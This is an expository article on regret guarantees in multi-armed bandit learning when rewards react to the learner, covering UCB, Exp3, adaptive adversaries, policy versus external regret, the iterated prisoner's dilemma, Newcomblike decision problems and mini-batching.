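# Regret guarantees for bandit learning when rewards depend on the learner's actions

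## What is a regret guarantee, and how can rewards depend on the learner?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options, or arms, in each of T rounds and receives a reward for that pick, without finding out what reward the other arms would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler repeatedly choosing which of several machines to play. As Lumbreras Zarapico recounts in *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where the arms are treatments and each round brings a new patient, and Robbins later gave it the form that most researchers use. Websites now use the same mathematics to choose advertisements, page layouts and news articles. The learner must try arms to find out which is good (exploration), but every trial of a bad arm gives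 up reward that it could have had by staying with the best one so far (exploitation).

Take a news site with three headlines for the same story. It shows each visitor one of them and earns a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. After 10,000 visitors it has 520 clicks, which is its total reward. Suppose that the best of the three headlines, shown to all 10,000 visitors, would have drawn 600. That figure is the benchmark, and the regret is the difference, 80 clicks. In general, with x(i,t) for the reward of arm i in round t and I(t) for the arm that the learner picks,

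regret = max over i of [x(i,1) + … + x(i,T)] − [x(I(1),1) + … + x(I(T),T)].

A regret guarantee is a theorem that gives an upper bound on regret for every environment in a stated class. The most important property of the bound is how it grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), the average regret per round goes to zero, so the learner eventually does as well as the benchmark on average. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner may keep falling short of the benchmark by the same amount per round forever.

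Rewards and choices are usually random, so theorems bound average regret, which can be defined in two ways. Expected regret compares the learner with the arm that turned out best on the rewards actually drawn, while pseudo-regret compares it with the arm whose expected total reward is highest. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret and is easier to bound, so most proofs start by bounding it.

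We can picture the rewards as a table with K rows, one per arm, and T columns, one per round. The learner uncovers one cell in each column. The benchmark is the sum of a whole row. That sum equals what the learner would have earned by always playing that arm only if the values in the covered cells don't depend on which cells the learner uncovers. Both classical theories of bandits rely on this assumption, though at different points.

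### Fixed distributions and confidence bounds

In the stochastic setting, each arm has its own probability distribution on [0,1], unknown to the learner, and every play of the arm draws a fresh reward from it. The protocol in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) includes the crucial condition that the environment draws the reward "independently from the past". Let the gap Δ(i) be the mean reward of the best arm minus that of arm i. Pseudo-regret is then the sum, over the inferior arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays, so bounding it amounts to bounding how often the learner plays those arms.

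The best-known method is UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Lai and Robbins introduced the technique in 1985, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version for bounded rewards on which later work builds. In round t the learner computes for each arm

(average reward of arm i so far) + √(α ln t / 2n(i)),

where n(i) is the number of times it has played arm i and α is a constant above 2, and it plays the arm with the highest result. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it. In the second case the extra term, the bonus, shrinks with each play until the average has to speak for itself.

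For this rule, the pseudo-regret is at most the sum, over the inferior arms, of 2α ln T / Δ(i) + α/(α − 2). With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and α = 3, this bound is about 556 after 10,000 rounds and about 832 after a million, so playing 100 times as many rounds raises the bound by only about half. Lai and Robbins also proved that logarithmic growth is the best possible for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind.

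The bound has the gap in the denominator, so it becomes useless when two arms are nearly equal. But playing the worse arm then adds little regret, at most T × Δ(i) in total. Combining these two facts gives a bound of order √(KT ln T) that holds for any gaps. MOSS, a refinement of UCB, removes the logarithm and reaches order √(KT). No algorithm can beat that rate on all problems. Some arm gets at most T/K plays, which are too few to distinguish a mean of 1/2 from a mean of 1/2 + √(K/T). Missing a difference of that size for T rounds adds about √(KT) regret.

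The UCB proof needs the past to be irrelevant when it bounds how often the arms' averages mislead. When UCB plays an inferior arm i, at least one of three things is true: the best arm's score has fallen below its true mean, arm i's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or arm i has had fewer than 2α ln T / Δ(i)² plays. The third can hold in only a limited number of these rounds, which produce the logarithmic term. The proof uses a concentration inequality to show that the first two are rare. The average of s independent draws from one distribution misses its mean in a given direction by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2sε²). With the bonus in place of ε, this bound is t to the power −α, small enough that the total over all rounds is a constant.

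That step fails if playing an arm changes its reward. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.8 for its first 100 plays and 0.2 afterwards, while a second arm always gives 0.6. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has played the first arm 200 times and the second 800 times. The first arm's average is 0.5 and its bonus (with α = 3) is 0.23, so the interval around the average runs from 0.27 to 0.73 and excludes the arm's current value of 0.2. UCB still plays the first arm again, because its score of 0.73 beats the second arm's 0.71. The bonus accounts for noise in the draws but not for changes in the mean.

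### Arbitrary rewards and exponential weights

Many real problems don't have fixed reward distributions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives online advertising and routing as examples where the reward of a decision may drift. The adversarial setting makes no assumption that rewards come from distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as a rigged casino, whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round to any number between 0 and 1. In the protocol of *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the adversary may know the learner's algorithm and the history of play, and the only restriction is that it must fix each round's losses before the learner's random draw.

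The guarantee depends on that draw. If the learner doesn't randomize, the owner can predict its next choice. When that choice is arm 1, he gives arm 2 a reward of 1 and every other arm 0. When it is any other arm, he gives arm 1 a reward of 1 and every other arm 0. The learner earns nothing over T rounds, while the rewards of either arm 1 or arm 2 total at least T/2.

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards. Its algorithm, Exp3, assigns each arm a probability and uses these probabilities to draw the next arm at random. The analysis is simpler with losses, defined as 1 minus the reward. After each round, Exp3 estimates the loss of every arm. The estimate for the arm it played is the observed loss divided by the probability of playing that arm, and the estimate for every other arm is zero. Exp3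 adds these estimates to a running total for each arm and makes the next probabilities proportional to exp(−η × running total), where η is a step size. Arms with large estimated losses quickly become unlikely to be played, but their probability never reaches zero.

Dividing the observed loss by the arm's probability corrects for the missing observations. An arm with probability 0.1 and a true loss of 0.6 gets an estimate of 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. So Exp3 has an unbiased loss estimate for every arm, although it receives only one arm's loss each round.

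With a suitable step size η, Exp3 has pseudo-regret of at most √(2KT ln K) over T rounds with K arms. For ten arms, that is about 679 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.07 per round, and about 6,790 after a million, or 0.007 per round. The bound is the sum of two terms, ln K / η from starting with no preference among the arms and ηKT/2 from noise in the estimates. The best η makes them equal. UCB's logarithmic bound is much smaller, but it holds in far fewer environments. On certain fixed sequences of rewards, UCB has regret proportional to T.

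The estimates stay unbiased even if the rewards react to the learner's earlier actions. This part of the proof takes everything before round t as given and requires only that the losses of round t are fixed before the learner draws its action. An owner who has watched every earlier play meets this requirement by setting the losses before the next draw.

Exp3's proof compares the learner's losses with the sum of each arm k's losses over all rounds, given the learner's own history of play. If the losses don't depend on the learner's actions, that sum is the total loss from always playing arm k. If they do, always playing arm k might have led to different losses, so Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous in this case. Policy regret fixes the comparison by using the losses the learner would have had by playing arm k throughout. Reactive rewards violate an assumption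 that UCB's theorem needs, while Exp3's theorem remains true but its benchmark becomes harder to interpret.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) make the distinction exact by writing the loss in round t as a function of the learner's sequence of actions up to and including round t. The adversary can then choose all its loss functions before the game starts without losing any power, since each function can encode any reaction to the learner's past actions.

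An oblivious adversary's functions depend only on the current action. An adaptive adversary's functions may also depend on any earlier actions. An m-memory-bounded adversary is between the two, with functions that depend on the current action and the m actions before it. It is oblivious when m = 0. A penalty for switching arms is a case of m = 1, because it depends on the current arm and the previous one.

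None of these definitions requires the adversary to intend harm. For example, a reader who is tired of a topic is an adaptive adversary.

For an oblivious adversary, a bound on pseudo-regret that holds for every choice of rewards also bounds expected regret. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that this need not hold for an adaptive adversary. Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, closes this technical gap by adding a little uniform exploration and slightly raising its reward estimates. With probability 1 − δ, its regret is at most 5.15 √(KT ln(K/δ)), even against an adaptive adversary. This rate is nearly as good as the rate for pseudo-regret, but the benchmark is still a single action's total reward under the rewards that the learner's own history produced.

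### How rewards come to depend on the learner

A reward is endogenous if its actual or reported value depends on what the learner did earlier or on how it behaves. The term covers several different situations.

Earlier actions may change the true rewards of later ones. If the news site runs exaggerated headlines, visitors click, feel cheated, and click less the following week on whatever the site shows them. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in recommender systems and advertising, where repeated recommendations can shift a user's hidden preferences and so all future rewards. The effect may stay within one arm, as when people tire of a repeated joke, or spread to the others. An early paper by Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, extended its results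 to reward distributions that depend "to some extent" on previous plays and observed rewards.

Actions may also change the observed reward without changing the true reward. Suppose the site wants interested readers but counts clicks, and one page layout puts the headline where a scrolling thumb lands. That layout gets more clicks without attracting more interest. UCB and Exp3 receive only the observed reward, so their theorems bound regret in clicks. If the accidental taps arrive at a constant rate, every assumption behind UCB holds, and the learner settles on the misleading layout with logarithmic regret. Raising the observed reward by changing how it is generated is usually called reward tampering.

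Rewards can also depend on the learner because people or other agents respond to it. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model that may reply "I don't know" when its confidence is below a threshold, which it learns from signals such as a user's thumbs up or down. They allow the user to be an adaptive adversary, meaning that the next question and its correct answer may depend on all earlier exchanges, but not on the reply the system is about to give. They measure regret on the losses that actually occurred, so the benchmark doesn't account for the different questions users might have asked if the threshold had been stricter from the start. Such responses can change the true reward (the reader leaves) or just the report (the reader taps thumbs up out of habit), so this category overlaps with the other two. It still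 needs separate attention because people can form expectations about what the learner will do with their answers and act on those expectations.

### A model with states

The standard model for actions with lasting effects is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner sees the environment's current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The Markov property is the assumption that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the learner an action for each state. An ordinary stochastic bandit is an MDP with a single state, as *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation* (2019) points out, so the learner's actions cannot change the state.

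The news site makes a small MDP with two states and two actions. The numbers are invented and give the average reward per round.

| State of the readers | Sensational headline | Plain headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wary | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A sensational headline leaves readers wary in the next round, and a plain one leaves them trusting. A site that always runs plain headlines earns 0.6 per round. A site that always runs sensational headlines earns 0.8 in the first round and 0.3 in every round after that.

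Any m-memory-bounded adversary with a fixed rule can be modelled as an MDP whose state is the list of the last m actions. With K arms there are K to the power m such lists, so ten arms and a memory of three already give 1,000 states. Arora and colleagues raise this exponential growth as a drawback. The learner may also be unable to observe the state, as when the site records only clicks and not the readers' trust. The model is then a partially observable MDP, and the learner has to infer the state from what it observes.

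### Change that the learner causes and change that it does not

Bandit theory has a large literature on rewards that change over time. Hwang and colleagues explain that most of it does not cover rewards that depend on the learner's actions, because it treats the change as exogenous, meaning that it happens whatever the learner does.

The usual tools fit that assumption. A sliding window computes each arm's average from only the most recent rounds. A variation budget, V, caps the total change in the mean rewards over the T rounds, and the regret bound grows with V. Another approach strengthens the benchmark from one fixed arm to any sequence of arms with at most S switches. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Exp3.P has expected regret of order √(KTS ln(KT/S)) against this stronger benchmark.

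If the news cycle, rather than the site, determines whether the readers in the table are trusting or wary, the site should always run the sensational headline, because its reward is 0.2 higher in both states. A sliding-window method will learn this. If the headlines themselves change the readers' state, as in the MDP, the sensational headline's reward is still 0.2 higher in every round and the method still settles on it, but the site now gets 0.3 per round when it could have had 0.6. A shorter window doesn't help, because the estimates of each headline's current reward are already accurate. They leave out how today's headline affects tomorrow's readers. The switching benchmark doesn't measure this loss either, because running the sensational headline in every round is the best sequence for the rewards that actually occurred.

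The variation budget V works worst. Once the site settles on sensational headlines, readers stay wary and the mean rewards stop changing, so each headline's total change is a single drop of 0.5 after the first round. By this measure the environment is almost stationary, and a bound that grows with V looks excellent even though the site earns half of what it could. If the site had alternated between the two headlines, the same readers would have produced a jump of 0.5 every round, and V would have grown in proportion to T. V describes the environment when change is exogenous, but here it depends on the learner's actions, so a small V may only mean that the learner has stopped trying anything else.

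## What does a standard regret bound still say when the environment reacts?

Exp3's regret bound still holds when rewards react to the learner's earlier choices, but its benchmark doesn't account for how rewards would have reacted to different choices. *Competing Against Adaptive Agents by Minimizing Counterfactual Notions of Regret* (Marinov, 2021) mentions patients, who respond to their treatments, and drivers, who respond to a self-driving car.

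### Two benchmarks

Write R(a(1), …, a(t)) for the reward in round t when the learner has played arm a(1) in round 1, a(2) in round 2, and so on up to a(t). As before, I(t) is the arm that the learner actually picks. E stands for the average over its random draws. Against the best fixed arm,

external regret = max over k of E[sum over t of R(I(1), …, I(t−1), k)] − E[sum over t of R(I(1), …, I(t))],

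policy regret = max over k of [sum over t of R(k, …, k, k)] − E[sum over t of R(I(1), …, I(t))].

External regret and policy regret both subtract what the learner earned from the reward for playing a fixed arm k. External regret calculates the reward for k using the learner's actual history, while policy regret uses a history in which every earlier action was also k. Arora and colleagues describe the external benchmark as the reward of a player who somehow plays k secretly while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's actual actions.

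Against an oblivious adversary, rewards don't depend on the learner's past actions, so external regret and policy regret are equal. Against an adaptive one, either can be larger. External regret can even fall because the learner has lowered the rewards of the arms it is compared with. Suppose that after the learner plays a certain arm, every arm pays 0 in the next round. A learner that finds this arm and stays on it earns nothing after the first round, but every other arm also pays 0 in those rounds, so external regret stays below 1 forever. Arora and colleagues, who came up with this kind of algorithm, remark that it only learns to make the alternatives look worse. If always playing another arm would have paid 0.9 per round, policy regret grows by about 0.9 per round.

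Later papers extend policy regret to games with states, in which the learner picks a whole policy for each episode. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, so the opponent's response stops changing once the learner has used one policy for m episodes. The benchmark is the fixed policy that does best against the response it eventually produces. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers a zero-sum game in which the opponent always gives the reply that is worst for the learner's current policy. The best policy under this benchmark is the learner's part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

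### An opponent that copies the learner's last move

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Let the learner's rewards be as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 1 | 0.2 |

In the current round, defecting gives the learner 0.4 more reward than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 0.2 more if the opponent defects. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. This opponent is an adaptive adversary with a memory of one round.

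A learner that defects in all of 1,000 rounds earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 999, for a total of 200.8. We calculate its external regret by keeping the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 999 defections. Against those moves, cooperating would have earned 0.6 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so defection is the best fixed arm and external regret is 0. Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted. Constant cooperation would have led the opponent to cooperate throughout and earned the learner 600, so policy regret is 600 − 200.8 = 399.2.

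A learner that always cooperates earns 600 and has no policy regret. Its external regret is 400, because its opponent cooperated in every round and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 1,000. The table also includes a learner that alternates, starting with a defection.

| Learner's play | Total reward | Secret cooperation | Secret defection | External regret | Policy regret |
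|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 200.8 | 0.6 | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Always cooperate | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Alternate | 500 | 300 | 600 | 100 | 100 |

No real player can earn the 1,000 that secret defection earns against a steady cooperator. The best sequence of moves earns 600.4, by cooperating for 999 rounds and defecting in the last, when the opponent can no longer respond. Complete policy regret is regret against the best sequence rather than the best fixed arm. For constant cooperation, it is 0.4.

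Each time the learner cooperates in this game, it earns 0.2 or 0.4 less than secret defection would have earned in that round, so its external regret is at least 0.2 times the number of cooperations. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 527, so on average it cooperates at most about 2,630 times. The bound therefore guarantees that Exp3 does badly, earning on average at most 0.22 per round when constant cooperation would have earned 0.6.

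Exp3 ends up defecting, and a sliding-window method settles on sensational headlines at the news site, because both score each arm by its immediate reward. The benefit of cooperating comes one round later, when the opponent cooperates in return, and Exp3 credits it to whichever arm it plays in that round.

The result is no better if the opponent learns in the same way. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players keep external regret sublinear, their average play can converge only to mutual defection, where each gets 0.2. If both play tit-for-tat, each gets 0.6, but their external regret grows linearly.

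### When the two regrets conflict

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret seems like the stricter standard. Against the copying opponent, no learner can keep both low over many rounds, because every move is either a cooperation or a defection. Each cooperation adds at least 0.2 to external regret. Each defection, apart from a last-round effect, lowers the learner's total reward by at least 0.2 once the opponent has replied, which raises policy regret.

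Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that such conflicts exist for every fixed memory length from 2 upwards. In their construction for two arms, A and B, the reward is

- 1/2 for playing A when the previous two plays were both A,
- 1 for playing B when the previous two plays were both A,
- 0 in all other cases.

Always playing A yields a reward of 1/2 per round. Switching to B yields 1 once, but the next two rounds yield 0, so those three rounds total 1 instead of 1.5. A learner with low policy regret must therefore play A almost all the time. External regret compares this learner's reward with what B would have yielded in each round if the history of A plays had stayed the same. B would have yielded 1 in nearly every round, so external regret over T rounds is about T/2.

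A learner with low external regret must instead play B nearly every time it has just played A twice. The best it can do is repeat A, A, B, which earns 1/3 per round and has policy regret of about T/6. This sequence contradicts the published proof's claim that play with low external regret earns almost nothing, but the theorem still holds because 1/3 is less than 1/2. The theorem does need a rule that treats the two arms differently. Under the simpler, symmetric rule in the paper's main text, a learner that repeats A, A, B, B earns 1/2 per round on average, and neither kind of regret grows.

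### When both players are learning

No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary, so a positive result has to restrict how the opponent behaves. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that many real opponents are trying to increase their own rewards, often by running a learning algorithm, rather than to cause the learner regret. In a game between two such players, a player can have both low external regret and low policy regret.

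The condition is that the opponent's algorithm is stable. Take the opponent's move probabilities in some round, and ask how different they would have been if the learner had played other moves in the last m rounds. Add up these differences over all T rounds and call the expected total S(T). The algorithm is stable if S(T) grows more slowly than T. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that if both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, each player's expected policy regret is at most

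C × S(T) + (the player's own external regret),

where C depends only on that player's rewards.

The proof splits policy regret into two parts. The first is the difference between what a fixed move would earn if the opponent reacted to it and what it would earn if the opponent didn't. A stable opponent reacts little, so this difference is at most C × S(T). The second is the difference between what the fixed move would earn without that reaction and what the player actually earned, which is external regret.

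Exp3 is stable because, with the usual step size, one observation changes its probabilities by only order 1/√T on average. Different moves in the last m rounds can therefore change them by about m/√T, which adds up to order m√T over T rounds. The same holds for multiplicative weights, a relative of Exp3 for players who see what every move would have earned. So if each player uses one of these algorithms and m is fixed, policy regret is of order √T, the same rate as external regret.

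Tit-for-tat is as unstable as an algorithm can be, since changing the learner's last move always changes tit-for-tat's next move. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the example with the copying opponent. Liu and colleagues object that an opponent insensitive to recent history has lost much of the ability to adapt that policy regret was meant to capture.

The theorem also uses a weaker notion of policy regret than the formula given earlier. For each round t, it compares the player's reward with what the player would have earned by switching to a fixed move m rounds earlier, keeping all earlier moves unchanged. If the opponent remembers only m rounds, this is the same as having played the fixed move from the start. That equivalence is not guaranteed for Exp3, which accumulates evidence from the whole game. In the following game, each cell gives the learner's reward and then the opponent's.

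| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays up | 0.4, 1 | 0.8, 0 |
| Learner plays down | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1 |

Whichever action the opponent plays, up gives the learner 0.2 more than down. If both players run Exp3, the learner settles on up, the opponent settles on left in response, and the learner earns 0.4 per round. If the learner had played down from the start, the opponent's Exp3 would have learned to play right, and the learner would have earned about 0.6 per round. Its full policy regret is therefore about 0.2 per round. The theorem's version of policy regret doesn't count this loss, because after only m rounds of down the opponent would still be playing left, and the learner would get 0.2 instead of 0.4. The two regrets are therefore compatible here only if we ignore how the opponent responds when the learner commits to an action for a long time.

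Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with measuring memory by the learner's actions alone. An opponent that looks back only one round can still punish a single defection forever. Suppose it defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. Once the learner defects, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defections keep it defecting in every round after that. Their alternative, repeated policy regret, evaluates a benchmark strategy by letting all players respond to the history that strategy would have produced. The benchmark may respond to the opponent and change over time, so tit-for-tat can be a benchmark as well as an opponent. When both players use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, this regret is sublinear. In general, keeping it sublinear requires limits on how much the benchmark varies and on how strongly both sides' strategies depend on the past.

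Each kind of regret also has a corresponding notion of equilibrium. If both players have sublinear external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, neither player would gain on average by switching to one fixed move if the other carried on as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

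Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that when both players have sublinear policy regret, in the paper's m-round sense, play converges to the set of policy equilibria. A policy equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules instead of pairs of moves. With a memory of one round, each rule maps the other player's last move to a player's own next move. Drawing a pair of rules from the distribution in each round produces a random sequence of move pairs, each depending only on the one before. The distribution is a policy equilibrium if this process has a steady state in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed move, given that the other player's rules would respond to it.

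For example, if both players use tit-for-tat, then once they both cooperate, they continue to do so and earn 0.6 each. If one switched to constant defection, the other would defect in response, and the first would earn 0.2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a steady state of a policy equilibrium, although it isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that every coarse correlated equilibrium can also arise from a policy equilibrium, so mutual defection is still possible, and low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation.

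### Rewards that depend on the learner's probabilities

An environment can also react to how likely the learner is to take each action, before the learner acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and this trial may well favor careful driving. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

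Bell and colleagues model a reacting environment as a Newcomblike decision process, an MDP in which rewards and transitions may depend directly on the learner's policy. With a single state, it is a bandit whose rewards depend on the learner's action probabilities. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise.

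In their bandit version, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. After dividing their rewards by 20 to fit the range from 0 to 1, the average rewards are

- one box: 0.5p,
- both boxes: 0.5p + 0.25.

Taking both boxes earns 0.25 more than taking one box at every value of p. But the learner's average reward over both actions is 0.25 + 0.25p, so it earns the most, 0.5 per round, by always taking one box. Always taking both boxes earns 0.25 per round.

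Exp3's regret bound holds in this environment because the predictor fills the box before the learner draws its action. Each time the learner takes one box, it adds 0.25 to its external regret on average. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167, so the learner takes one box at most about 670 times on average and earns less than 0.27 per round.

Bell and colleagues prove a similar result for value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They assume that the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimate goes to 1, and that the estimates become accurate if the policy converges. Many standard methods meet the second condition if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face rewards that vary continuously with the policy. Under these assumptions, the policy can converge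 only to one that is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows this policy. For a bandit, a ratifiable policy is one that has no external regret if the learner uses it in every round.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a value-based learner that converges gets the worse result. A learner that stops exploring might settle on one box, but only because it no longer tries taking both. Some problems can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose the learner has to match an opponent who draws from the same policy, and matching on one action gives twice the reward of matching on the other. Always playing the lower-reward action is ratifiable too, because a single deviation would fail to match.

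Every Newcomblike decision process with continuous rewards and transitions has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts the traveler's policy and goes where he expects to find the traveler. The reward is 1 if they are in different cities and 0 if they meet. If each independently goes to Damascus with probability p, the average reward is 2p(1 − p). Choosing each city with probability 1/2 gives 0.5, and always choosing the same city gives 0. The best fixed arm is therefore useless as a benchmark here, and a meaningful policy regret must also compare the learner with randomized policies.

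The even mixture is also the only ratifiable policy, but an ε-greedy learner cannot converge to it. With probability 1 − ε, such a learner plays the action that looks best, and otherwise it explores, so at any moment it strongly favors one city. If ε is 0.01, its average reward is about 0.02 per round, even if it goes to each city equally often over time, because Death responds to the learner's current probabilities, not its long-run frequencies.

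A softmax learner can do better. It chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and a parameter called the temperature controls how random these choices are. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives half the full reward, so the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. They tried many schedules for lowering the temperature, running the learner at least 20,000 times on each, with 5,000 rounds per run. If the temperature fell slowly enough, the learner reliably found the best policy.

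Slow cooling doesn't guarantee convergence in general. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They proved that learners of this kind almost surely never converge to it. They also ran ε-greedy learners on a version of rock-paper-scissors where losses count ten times as much as wins and the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities. The learners kept moving from one action to another, staying longer with each as time went on. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that even the overall frequencies of the actions never settle.

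Suppose a bandit learner almost always plays its current favorite action, and the share of rounds it gives each action does settle. Those shares then provably meet two conditions. First, all the actions that keep a positive share must pay equally well when the learner plays them with near certainty. Second, if there is more than one such action, then while the learner sticks to any one of them, some other action must pay at least as well. Otherwise the learner could stay with its favorite forever. Death in Damascus meets both conditions, because each city pays nothing to a traveler who is sure to go there, while the other city would pay the full reward.

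Whether a bandit learner does well in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor forecasts. In most versions, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player cannot randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent this case. The reward then depends on the action taken, so a bandit learner that tries both options finds that taking one box pays more if the predictor is accurate enough. The learner goes wrong only when the prediction follows the learner's general tendency, because a rare trial of one box then barely changes the prediction.

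One possible remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies rather than single actions. Bell and colleagues say this avoids the problem in principle but leave open how practical it is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that compares policies directly in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across a set of possible environments. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, so taking one box is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they tested. However, they had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also report that their regret bounds are still linear.

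## Can any algorithm guarantee low policy regret?

No algorithm can keep its policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this with an environment that penalizes the learner in every later round for one particular first move. They also showed that if rewards depend only on the learner's actions over a fixed number of recent rounds, a small change to Exp3 reduces policy regret to order T^(2/3). Later work established that no algorithm can improve on this exponent for policy regret in general, although Exp3's external regret grows more slowly, at √T.

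### A first move that the learner can't take back

The learner has no information about the environment before round 1, so its algorithm alone determines how likely it is to play each arm first. At least one of the K arms, say arm y, has a probability p of 1/K or more of being played first. In round 1, every arm gives a reward of 1. From round 2 on, every arm gives a reward of 0 if the learner played y first, and 1 otherwise.

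A learner that begins with y earns 1 in total, while always playing any other arm would have earned T. Expected policy regret is therefore p(T − 1), which is at least (T − 1)/K. With two arms and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 500,000. External regret is 0 because all the arms give the same reward in every round, so switching arms without affecting later rewards would have earned the same total.

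More exploration doesn't help, and neither does seeing the rewards of all the arms, because the first action alone causes the regret. The environment can pick y at random, without using the learner's algorithm, and every algorithm then begins with y with probability 1/K. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* applies the same argument to games with states, where y becomes the policy that the learner is most likely to use in the first episode.

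Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that defeats Exp3 without doing anything irreversible. It runs Exp3 on the learner's history and sets each arm's loss to the probability Exp3 currently gives it. The arm Exp3 favors most is therefore the worst one to play. Exp3's probabilities converge to the uniform distribution, and its loss is about 1/K per round.

Now suppose the learner plays arm k in every round instead. The adversary still runs Exp3's update on this history. Arm k's loss equals its probability, and Exp3 estimates the loss by dividing it by that same probability, so the estimate is always 1. Arm k's total estimated loss then rises by 1 per round, so its probability and its actual loss both fall exponentially. With two arms, a million rounds and the step size given earlier for Exp3, always playing one arm loses about 833 in total, while Exp3 loses about 500,000.

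Exp3 could escape this environment at any time by staying with one arm for a few thousand rounds, but it never does. It redraws its arm every round, so it never observes what a long stay would earn.

### Playing in blocks

Against an m-memory-bounded adversary, the learner gets useful information by playing one arm for many rounds in a row. After m rounds on the same arm, the next reward from that arm is what it would have been if the learner had played it from the start. This model also covers rewards that arrive a fixed number of rounds late.

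Arora and colleagues use mini-batching to turn an existing bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The method splits the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, the algorithm picks an arm, and the learner plays it for all τ rounds. The algorithm receives no feedback until the block ends, when it makes one update using the block's average reward. The algorithm therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with T/τ rounds.

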